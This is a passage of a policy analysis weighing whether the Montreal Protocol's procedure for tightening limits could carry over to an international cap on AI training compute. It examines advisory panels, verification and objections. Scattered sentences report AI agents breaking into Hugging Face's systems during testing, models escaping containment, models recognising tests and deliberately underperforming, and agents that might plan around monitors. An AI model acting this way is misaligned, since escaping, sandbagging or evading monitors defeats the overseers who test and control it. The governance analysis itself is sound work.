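The parties could allow for the delay by adopting a stricter limit than the one they wanted on the day of the vote. If they expected thresholds to weaken by a factor of 3.4 before an adjustment took effect, they could set the limit 3.4 times lower. It would then take effect about 1.7 times too strict if methods improved at the slow end of the range, or about twice as loose as intended if they improved at the fast end. Those errors are tolerable for a threshold that is only a rough proxy for danger. The parties would have to repeat the process for every adjustment, though, and any failure to agree would leave the old limit in place for another year.

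The ratified schedule could deal with that failure by automatically cutting the limit to a third of its previous value every year unless the parties voted to stop. The original Montreal Protocol treated its 50 per cent cut in CFCs in much the same way. Under such a schedule, a state that wanted looser controls would have to assemble a majority, because blocking decisions would leave the cuts in place.

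The schedule would still depend on a guess about how fast methods improve. If it assumed a threefold gain each year, the limit after three years would be about 5.4 times too loose if methods improved at the fast end of the range, and about 4.5 times too strict at the slow end. The parties could correct the limit each year using new measurements. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, a technical body would test models trained between the two thresholds, which would show directly how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

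A harder problem is that the steps would soon make the limit hard to enforce. If the limit started at 10^24 and fell to a third of its previous level each year, after four cuts it would be about 1.2 × 10^22, just above the floor suggested earlier. Sixteen H100s could reach that in nine days. To keep the two-year margin against hidden training, the treaty would have to regulate clusters with a fifth of the computing power of a single H100, which some home computers have. Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. Automatic steps could therefore keep a compute limit meaningful for a few years, but after that the treaty would need to rely on other controls, such as those on research.

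### Shorter notice and provisional limits

Drafters could shorten much of the 14 months, because much of it is waiting time. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues cite, argue for revising compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. With 30 days' notice, immediate circulation and entry into force 30 days after adoption, an adjustment would take two months, during which a threshold would weaken by only about a fifth. Such a schedule would require a body that sat all year, or delegates with the power to decide by video call, and small governments would have little time to consult anyone.

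National law would have to change as fast as the treaty's limits, which the American rule on HCFCs did not. A few large companies train frontier models, so a regulator would have far fewer firms to notify than with refrigerants, but it would still need the legal power to enforce a new limit immediately. Each party could grant that power in advance by passing a law that bans training above the treaty's limit "as adjusted".

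The drafters would also need a rule for training runs already under way, which can last for months. If a lower limit applied to them, a company could lose its investment in a run that was legal when it began. Exempting them would encourage companies to start large runs as soon as they heard of a proposal, which is another reason for shorter notice. A compromise would exempt only the runs that a company had declared before the proposal went out.

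Signed updates to chips could shorten the last step to days, but no such system is ready to use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip controls able to withstand covert tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of little progress in the year after the estimate was published. A government that had lost a vote could also refuse to install the update. To prevent this, the chips would have to stop working without it, and few governments would buy chips that a foreign majority could switch off.

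Provisional limits could take effect before the parties had agreed to them. The thirty-day power in the superintelligence draft is fast enough, but the American or Chinese member could end the change after a month by withholding approval, and the draft leaves unclear whether the director-general could then impose it again. A stronger version would keep the provisional limit in force unless a majority voted it down at the next meeting of the parties. To make this acceptable, the treaty would probably have to allow the power to be used only to lower limits, not below the ratified floor, and only once for the same change.

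If one developer makes a sudden advance, an order aimed at a single training run may be more useful than any new threshold. Under the superintelligence draft, the technical body could pause a monitored run, or a whole class of them, if it saw worrying capabilities or behaviour. This would not require a new threshold, a notice period or a new national rule, but either council member could still veto it.

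## Which body could advise on AI controls

Before the parties to the Montreal Protocol tighten a limit, scientists report how much damage the chemicals are doing, and TEAP reports whether industry could manage without them, by when and at what cost. The parties to an AI treaty would need both kinds of advice. Several expert bodies already study the dangers of advanced AI, but none has the job of estimating what a stricter limit would cost or how soon developers could meet it.

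### The UN panel

The closest counterpart to the ozone treaty's scientific panels is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. Its 40 members come from universities, companies, governments, civil society and international organisations, and their terms run until February 2029, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. China and Russia voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). Two of the members are American and two are Chinese.

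The panel published its first report in July 2026. In September it added a brief on a break-in that summer, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, while OpenAI was testing them. The brief came out about two months after the break-in, so an international panel can report in much less than the year that the Montreal Protocol gives its experts. The UN does not review or approve the findings, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

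Like TEAP, the panel can inform policy but not prescribe it. It also cannot cover military uses of AI, which would be a serious gap for a treaty on training compute, because the same data centre can train civilian and military models. It cannot demand data from companies either. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) complains that developers largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share.

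The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents its findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting that sets no limits on AI. No decision has to be based on those findings. The next annual report is due for the Dialogue's second session, in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

The panel's closest work to TEAP's is its survey of more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes. It found little evidence of how well they work, and it plans a brief on how to measure that. It has also offered to take on new tasks from governments, which could include studying whether a limit is feasible. But the United States, which hosts most of the world's AI computing power, voted against appointing the panel and might not accept a limit based on its advice.

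### The safety report and the government institutes

Thirty governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. A group of 96 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first edition in January 2025 and an update that October, according to the encyclopaedia entry *International AI Safety Report*. A second edition followed in 2026. The participating governments nominated an advisory panel, but the writers decided the report's content.

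The report reviews research on the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them. The part on reducing risks overlaps with TEAP's work, since a treaty body would need to know which safeguards exist. But the report does not assess who could meet a proposed limit, or by what date. Its writers also have no power to obtain company data, and no government has to act on the report.

Government AI safety and security institutes know the models first-hand from testing them. By early 2025, Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had set up such institutes or similar bodies, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Each government runs its own, and they vary in size. The institutes publish test results and research on testing methods. They have also formed a network, but the UN panel counts it among forums that are "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

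Scholefield and colleagues propose that this network oversee audits of models and their developers, and that it be able to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. That would give the institutes real influence, but it would also make them responsible for both assessing risks and deciding what to do about them, which the ozone treaty keeps separate. TEAP can report an unwelcome finding without having to defend a decision based on it. An institute that also had to order a pause would face pressure over both the finding and the order, probably from its own government if the developer was a domestic company.

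### The European panel and its alerts

The European Union has gone furthest in connecting experts to a regulator. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission chose the members from applicants to an open call and announced all 60 on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms, and most are academics. Bengio is a member, and he also co-chairs the UN panel and led the safety report, so agreement among the two panels and the report is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no members in common.

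The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four fifths of the panel's members to come from EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of these countries. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. TEAP, by contrast, relies on employees of the companies it studies.

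The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model. Members can prepare one on their own initiative if they suspect that the model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", the category with the heaviest duties. A majority of the whole panel, 31 of the 60, must approve it. Once the AI Office has all the information it asks for, it has two weeks to decide whether to act.

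If the AI Office acts, it can demand documents, evaluate the model or request changes. The Commission can also classify the model as a systemic risk, which requires the developer to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If the AI Office does not act, it closes the alert. The regulation does not require it to explain why, although it must give reasons when it refuses the panel's requests for information.

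Those requests are the panel's only way to compel a company to hand over data. The member leading a task needs the support of 20 members, a third of the panel, and must then persuade the AI Office that the request is necessary and proportionate. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission asks the company for the information, but only the lead member and up to two colleagues may see it. A later alert would need 31 votes, so at least 28 would have to come from members who had not seen the information.

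The panel appears not to have issued any alerts. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, mentions none. It reports that the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. An alert would have added little, because the AI Office already knew about the incidents.

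The legal basis for going further is uncertain. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three campaign groups have complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. The groups also support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board, which would be another candidate to advise on AI controls if governments created it.

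### The Commission's power over the threshold

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the systemic-risk category. Article 51(3), as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, requires the Commission to amend this threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission does so by a delegated act, which changes some of a law's details as that law authorises. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to block the act, and either can extend this period to six.

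The Commission's power to change the threshold is the closest thing in AI to an ozone adjustment. A new threshold would apply to every developer that offers models in the EU, without a new law or a vote in any national parliament. But the Commission can change the threshold without an assessment from its scientific panel, and an alert from the panel does not start the process because it concerns a single model.

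The Commission appears not to have used this power either. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note in February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. In July, artificialintelligenceact.eu still listed the threshold as 10^25, and there is no sign of a change since.

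The pressure in Europe is probably to raise the threshold. The Act uses it to pick out the most capable models, which it no longer does when dozens of models pass it. A treaty that capped training to limit danger would need to lower its threshold as methods improved. The same experts could therefore respond to the same technical progress by recommending a higher or lower threshold, depending on its purpose.

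### How the candidates compare with TEAP

| Body | Size | Who chooses the members | Main subject | Company data | Must a decision rest on its work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEAP | 21, with over 150 including committees | The treaty's parties; co-chairs choose most committee members | Feasibility | From members who work in industry, and from governments | Yes, indirectly: adjustments need an assessment |
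| UN panel | 40 | UN General Assembly | Harm | What developers share or publish | No |
| International AI Safety Report | 96 for the first edition | Its chair, with an advisory panel that governments nominate | Harm and known safeguards | What developers share or publish | No |
| Government institutes | Varies by country | Each government | Testing models | Mostly what developers agree to share | No |
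| EU panel | 60 | European Commission | Harm, classification and testing methods | Through the AI Office, for up to three members | No, but the AI Office must respond to an alert |

The EU panel has the strongest formal powers of the AI bodies, but it serves one regulator and draws most of its members from one region. China and the United States are unlikely to let it assess their developers for a treaty. The UN panel has the right membership for that job but lacks the powers. Governments could give a panel with worldwide membership the EU panel's right to request data.

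A treaty could also give its experts an inspectorate. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five sets of international security arrangements in *Governing dual-use technologies* and concluded that governing bodies need strong technical expertise to keep up with new technology. The nuclear and chemical weapons agencies send their own inspectors, so they do not rely entirely on what governments tell them. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme stayed hidden until defectors exposed it. An AI panel that could use inspectors' findings would know more than any of the present bodies, and more than TEAP, which has no inspectors either.

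### What the panel would have to find out

TEAP assesses whether users of a controlled chemical have a substitute. If a government proposed lowering the limit on AI training, a similar panel could assess whether smaller or more specialised models would do the same job. It could list the main uses of models above the new limit, such as programming or drug research, and test how well models below the limit performed in each. It could then report which uses would suffer and which might need an exemption.

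Testers can answer this reasonably well with current methods, because developers have every reason to show what their models can do. The main risk is that a model's training data contained the answers, which makes the model look better than it is. Testers can reduce that risk by keeping their questions private.

The parties might instead allow large training runs only for developers that adopt a specified safeguard, such as software that monitors everything an AI agent does and passes suspicious actions to a person. The panel would have to report what the safeguard costs, how soon developers could install it and whether it works.

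Cost is the easiest of these to estimate. If a developer's agents take 10 million actions a day and the software flags one in a thousand, people must review 10,000 actions a day. At five minutes each, that takes about 830 hours, or an eight-hour day for 104 reviewers. The developer would also have to pay for the computing power the software uses. All of these figures can be measured, but most of them only by the developer.

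Only a few companies train frontier models, so a panel could ask each of them how long it would take to install a safeguard, but each would have a reason to exaggerate. On the Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), a company that sells a substitute can challenge a rival that says none exists. AI developers compete too, but nearly all of them would gain from a looser limit. Firms that sell monitoring tools would gain from a stricter one, so the panel should hear from them as well. Company engineers could sit on a committee that assesses cost and timing, while members with no stake in the answer judge whether a safeguard works.

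### Whether current tests can show that a safeguard works

In principle, the panel could test the monitoring software by having agents attempt harmful actions and counting how many the software missed. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a miss. That is feasible, but the result holds only if the attempts resemble what agents would do in real use.

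Test results are less reliable for AI controls than for chemicals. A fire-fighting gas works the same way in a laboratory as in an aircraft. An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that leading models are getting better at this. Test results may also go out of date quickly. It takes about ten years to develop an asthma inhaler with a new propellant, but the propellant stays the same throughout. A monitor that caught every attempt by this year's agents might miss some by next year's. In its brief on the Hugging Face break-in, the panel left open whether today's safeguards will still work once agents can understand them and plan around them.

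The brief also found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. A panel could advise on these now, because other industries have used them for years and know roughly what they cost. For example, it could recommend a date for properly isolating test computers long before anyone could certify that an agent would not try to escape.

Tests for dangerous abilities have a similar weakness. The researcher Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argues that completing such a test does not necessarily make a model dangerous, although a model that cannot complete it is probably safe in that respect. Answering questions about biology, for instance, is much easier than helping a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests more convincing experiments, such as a randomised trial of whether people without training get further with a model's help. But a poor score is reassuring only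 if the model was trying, and the UN panel warns that models could deliberately underperform. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

A treaty could deal with some of this uncertainty by deciding who has to prove what. Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe, much as farmers had to show that they had no feasible alternative to methyl bromide. The panel would then check this evidence instead of proving danger itself. But with the tests available in late 2026, developers might be unable to provide convincing evidence for the most capable models, in which case the requirement would amount to a ban on training them.

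## Objections to carrying the procedure over to AI, and the replies

Some writers on AI governance cite the ozone treaty as proof that governments can agree to give up a dangerous technology. For example, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes one international laboratory with the sole right to build the most advanced AI, points to the world's switch from CFCs to HFCs. Others ask what made the treaty work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists scientific agreement about the danger, alternative technologies, and financial help for those who stood to lose. It warns that AI develops quickly, involves many kinds of organisation, and gives rivals immediate reasons to compete.

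### Nothing else to sell

Companies that had to stop making CFCs could sell HFCs for the same refrigerators. AI developers would have no similar substitute to sell if they had to stop training more capable models, because customers pay for the same capability that governments fear. No large developer would gain from a ban as the makers of the new refrigerants did, so developers would have reason to fight every cut.

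One reply, made in the MAGIC proposal, is that most current AI development could continue. Models below a limit may do much of the work customers want done. Existing models would also stay in use, much as recycled halon has in aircraft.

As methods improve, developers could do more each year within the same limit, which would reduce the loss further. A compute limit would therefore not pause AI development, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. That makes a cap easier for companies to accept but also less protective.

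A limit might also push developers to create a substitute, which for AI would be an equally capable model that people could control. Controls on CFCs came before cheap replacements, and a rule that allowed large training runs only with proven safeguards would give developers a reason to invent those safeguards. OpenAI proposed something similar on 30 November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, it wants laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people and to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. The limits could loosen as confidence grew.

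Nobody can say when such a model will be available. DuPont could promise new refrigerants in about five years, but proving a model safe is much less predictable. Finke describes a 2025 project that paid people to break a model's safeguards. In about 3,000 hours, no tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. The project then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded within five days. The lack of a substitute is therefore a serious obstacle for the most capable models, and neither the ozone treaty's experts nor its fund provides a way to overcome it.

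### An imperfect measure and hidden training

A kilogram of CFC-11 destroys about the same amount of ozone whoever releases it, but a training run of a given size can produce a harmless or a dangerous model, depending on the data, methods and safeguards. Finke argues that the conditions that best capture the danger are usually the hardest to verify. Nobody has yet defined a limit on capabilities that a determined developer could not get around.

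Cheating would also do more damage under an AI cap than under the Montreal Protocol. Harm to the ozone layer adds up tonne by tonne, so a country that hid 4 per cent of its CFC production did a small share of the total harm, whereas one hidden training run could defeat the purpose of a cap. Suppose a country imports 500,000 H100 chips and inspectors can account for 96 per cent of them. Scher and colleagues' figure for a run of 10^24 operations is two years on 16 chips. At that rate, the missing 20,000 chips could finish the run in about 14 hours if they worked together without loss of efficiency. Foreign scientists could measure illegal CFC-11 in the air, but training only uses electricity and gives off heat, like any other work in a data centre.

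Governments could count chips earlier, at the factories that make them. *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023) describes how the Taiwanese company TSMC dominated the manufacture of advanced AI chips. TSMC relied on machines from the Dutch company ASML. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, explains that researchers compare control of this supply chain to control of nuclear material. However, a register of new chips would not cover those already sold, and China is trying to build its own supply chain.

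Arms control offers a model for the inspections. Under START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, inspectors stayed at certain missile factories day and night. They checked every vehicle large enough to carry a restricted item, according to Wasil and colleagues. Inspectors at a chip factory could do much the same. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can also constrain how companies build and release frontier models in ways that auditors can check.

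Unlike ozone reporting, AI inspections put secrets at risk, and the risk grows as a state reveals more to prove that it is complying. *Treaty-Following AI* counts this trade-off among the main hurdles for any agreement on advanced AI. The United States once rejected a way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might expose companies' proprietary information. AI companies keep their most valuable secrets, the models themselves, in the same buildings that inspectors would need to enter.

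*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states use AI agents designed to refuse any instruction that would break a particular treaty. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so agents that refused to help with an illegal training run could be a real obstacle to cheating. But a government that planned to cheat could use agents without the restriction, and the other parties would need inspections to detect this.

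Counting is probably good enough for large runs in known data centres. It can't yet rule out a secret run, and every cut in the limit makes one easier to hide.

### Military value and the talks on autonomous weapons

Unlike CFCs, frontier AI might give a country a decisive military advantage, through cyberattacks, intelligence or new weapons. Manheim (2026) argues in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* that the possible gain from breaking an AI agreement is so large that the agreement would be unstable. A government that expects such a gain is unlikely to let other countries vote on how powerful its models may be.

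The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can identify and attack targets with little or no human oversight, are the best recent evidence. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. After 13 years of discussion, the parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to consider whether to negotiate rules. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed doing so.

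Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened over the week. At first, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text no longer committed the parties to a binding result, but Russia still objected. By half past three, the parties had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. They agreed to draw up "an instrument" by consensus within two years and left open whether it would be binding.

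About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Two thirds of 128 is 86, so supporters could probably have won a vote under a two-thirds rule. But the vote would only have allowed negotiations to start, and the opponents could have refused to join any resulting treaty. Governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by a vote in 2017, but Finke notes that no country with nuclear weapons has signed it.

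The Geneva talks are therefore stronger evidence against a new AI treaty than against a voting rule inside an existing one. Technical lists that powerful states have already accepted are a better comparison for the voting rule. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, who can vote if consensus fails, added the Novichok nerve agents to its lists despite the dispute with Russia. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which exporting countries coordinate controls on arms and on technology with military uses, requires consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that other members have accused Russia of blocking updates to the arrangement's lists. Two cases cannot prove that the voting rule made the difference, but they suggest that drafters should not leave an AI threshold to consensus among all parties.

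Powerful states sometimes accept a body that can outvote them. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology, which leaves those countries in the minority. Russia and China have lost votes there on Iran's nuclear programme, but those votes concerned another country's conduct. There is no clear case of a major power losing a vote on its own weapons and then complying.

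Another obstacle is the United States' lead over China. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, argues that arms control has succeeded only between equals and that Washington wants a two-year lead before it talks to Beijing. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gives the first claim some support. It capped the size of warships and their guns but allowed Japan a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to a figure Finke cites. That is close enough for each side to fear the other, but Washington may still hope to widen the gap before negotiating.

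A shared limit could still serve the security of both the U.S. and China. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact with common warning signs and enforceable brakes would not need trust. Each side would need to be confident that the other was also under restraint, which again depends on inspections. A treaty would also have to define what it controlled. When Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI at their November 2026 summit, they discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

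Powerful states would also want to be able to leave quickly. Finke recommends letting a party leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, because developers have built a frontier data centre in about that time and a country outside the treaty might do the same. If a new limit took eight months to enter into force, as under the Montreal Protocol, a state that lost a vote could leave before the limit bound it, so majority rule would work much like a right to opt out of the whole treaty.

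### No existing bargain to tighten

Article 2(9) could not have produced the limits of 1987, and AI has no limits yet for such a clause to tighten.

The first agreement on AI would also have to do more than the first agreement on ozone. Because ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, governments could begin with the Vienna Convention, which set no limits. AI advances much faster, so Finke proposes putting restrictions in force from the start and leaving only the conditions for relaxing them to later talks. Governments would have to make their hardest decision before they had any experience of working together under the treaty.

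An adjustment clause could make it easier for some countries to join a treaty. Countries that want strict controls can accept a weak limit if they expect to tighten it later, as happened with CFCs. But countries that fear strict controls may see the same clause as a reason to stay out. Some of them would be reassured if the ratified treaty set a floor below which adjustments could not lower the limit.

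A small group of countries could also start without the rest. In the 1980s, officials from Canada, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United States, known as the Toronto Group, pushed for a protocol to follow the Vienna Convention. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) recommends similar coalitions against cyberattacks. But the Toronto Group included the United States, which had accounted for about a third of the world's CFC production and use. An AI coalition without the United States and China could write a model agreement and test its procedures, but it would host only a small share of the world's AI computing power and could not restrain the leading developers.

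The small number of companies is more encouraging. The Stimson Center cites a count of only 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting chemicals when the ozone hole first caused concern. Frontier AI also depends on a few developers and chip makers, so a handful of governments could regulate most of the industry. This advantage may not last. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, then after three years a company could match today's frontier with one twenty-seventh of the compute, which many more companies could afford.

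Some of the leading companies are asking for restraint. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments in connection with a proposed slowdown, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). The public may support limits too. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reports a poll from that autumn in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The companies' commitments and the public's concern are not a bargain between states, but they make it easier for a government to offer one.

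### Rewards for joining

The ozone treaty used money to attract countries and trade bans to discourage them from staying out. Hatz describes a similar plan for AI, "Chips for Peace", which Cullen O'Keefe proposed in 2024. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and restrict chip supplies to countries outside the group. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that middle powers could also open their markets only to AI agents that met agreed standards.

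An AI treaty could also penalize countries that leave. In an online discussion of lessons from climate treaties, Schwab argues that the Paris climate agreement failed partly because countries could leave without penalty, and recommends tying an AI treaty to market access or legal liability. The United States has used the Paris agreement's exit clause twice.

These incentives would work best on countries that import chips and have no frontier developers. They would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. China already faces American export controls, which the United States tightened again just before the November summit, BigGo Finance reports. Threatening China with controls it already faces cannot push it to join, but offering to lift them might. The United States would then have to give up controls it regards as part of its security.

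Countries outside the leading group may also see a chip club as a way to keep them behind. Hatz recalls the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The ozone parties addressed a similar suspicion by giving developing countries money, later deadlines and half the power over the fund. An AI treaty could share access to computing power and models on comparable terms, though the countries that own them would be giving away something far more valuable than refrigerant technology.

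### Disagreement among experts

Ozone scientists broadly agreed, and measurements kept confirming their conclusions, but AI experts still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, what would cause it and whether anyone could prevent it. Finke expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. Even if governments appointed a council of experts, its members might be more cautious than those governments, or worry more about rogue AI and less about unemployment.

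Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 before scientists agreed. In the 1980s the evidence on how ultraviolet light affects people was inconclusive, and the link between some of the chemicals and ozone loss was unsettled, according to *World Ozone Day*, from the German development research institute IDOS. The scientific panel that persuaded DuPont reported six months after the Protocol was adopted. Scientific disagreement is a reason to make a treaty adjustable, because the parties can begin with a modest limit and change it as evidence comes in.

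Ozone scientists disagreed about things they could measure, and more measurements settled the matter. But much of the dispute over AI concerns models that nobody has built, and the evidence that would convince the doubters might come only from the kind of accident a treaty is meant to prevent.

Governments could get more agreement by asking experts narrower questions. Two experts who disagree about the risk of human extinction may agree on whether a particular model can break into a well-defended network. Schwab wants governments to make such capability benchmarks legally binding conditions for releasing a model, but admits that rapid progress makes them hard to set. Each benchmark would also cover only one danger. The Stimson Center contrasts the different harms in cyberspace with the single, well-defined risk of ozone loss, and suggests that independent panels define those harms before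 governments decide how to manage them. An AI treaty would probably need similar panels, since a lower compute limit might reduce one danger and do little about another.

### Other precedents

Those who prefer other precedents mostly cite treaties on security or transport. Finke calls START perhaps the closest match to a compute limit, because it combined detailed technical limits with inspections. But like any agreement between two rivals, it could fail if either side stopped cooperating. Russia stopped inspections under START's successor during the war in Ukraine, and that treaty has now expired.

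*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on the UN bodies for aviation and shipping, which set technical standards and continuously oversee safety. Both can update many of their rules without new ratifications, but a state can usually opt out of a particular change. This arrangement would suit standards for testing models or reporting accidents, where one country's absence does limited harm, but not a cap on training, because neither the United States nor China would accept a cap that the other could decline.

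Hatz argues that a precedent can be useful even when the technologies differ, partly because it can show what will not work. On that view, drafters can draw on more than one treaty. The Montreal Protocol has the best-tested method for changing a treaty's numbers, but it offers little guidance on inspections, for which drafters should look to arms control treaties.

### When the procedure could carry over

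The table lists the conditions that helped the procedure work for ozone and whether they hold for frontier AI:

| Condition | Ozone | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States have ratified a first limit | Yes, since 1989 | No |
| Governments can count what they limit | Yes, from factory and customs records | Partly: large runs and chips, but with no agreed definition |
| A small amount of cheating does little harm | Yes | No, for a cap on training |
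| Those who give something up get something in return | Yes, substitutes and the fund | Partly: smaller models, but no fund |
| The largest producers want a shared limit | Yes, by 1990 | Not yet: the United States and China have agreed to little beyond talks |
| Staying out costs more than joining | Yes, for most countries | Possible through chip supplies, but not for the United States |
| Experts can advise on the next limit | Yes | Partly: on dangers more than on feasibility |
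| Changes take effect before they are out of date | Yes | Only with a much faster timetable |

Drafters could meet some of these conditions themselves by defining the unit, shortening the timetable and setting up a panel on feasibility. Drafting alone could not provide a reliable way to find secret training runs or make the United States and China want the same limit. Until both of those conditions are met, a cap that a majority could tighten is unlikely to work.

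A duty to report could come sooner, because it needs fewer of the conditions. The parties could be required to tell one another about serious accidents and training runs above a threshold, and could vote to adjust what counted as each. If a government hid one run, the other reports would still be useful. No company would need a substitute, because none would have to stop training. The United States and China have already agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and a list of the incidents that each must report would give them something small to adjust.
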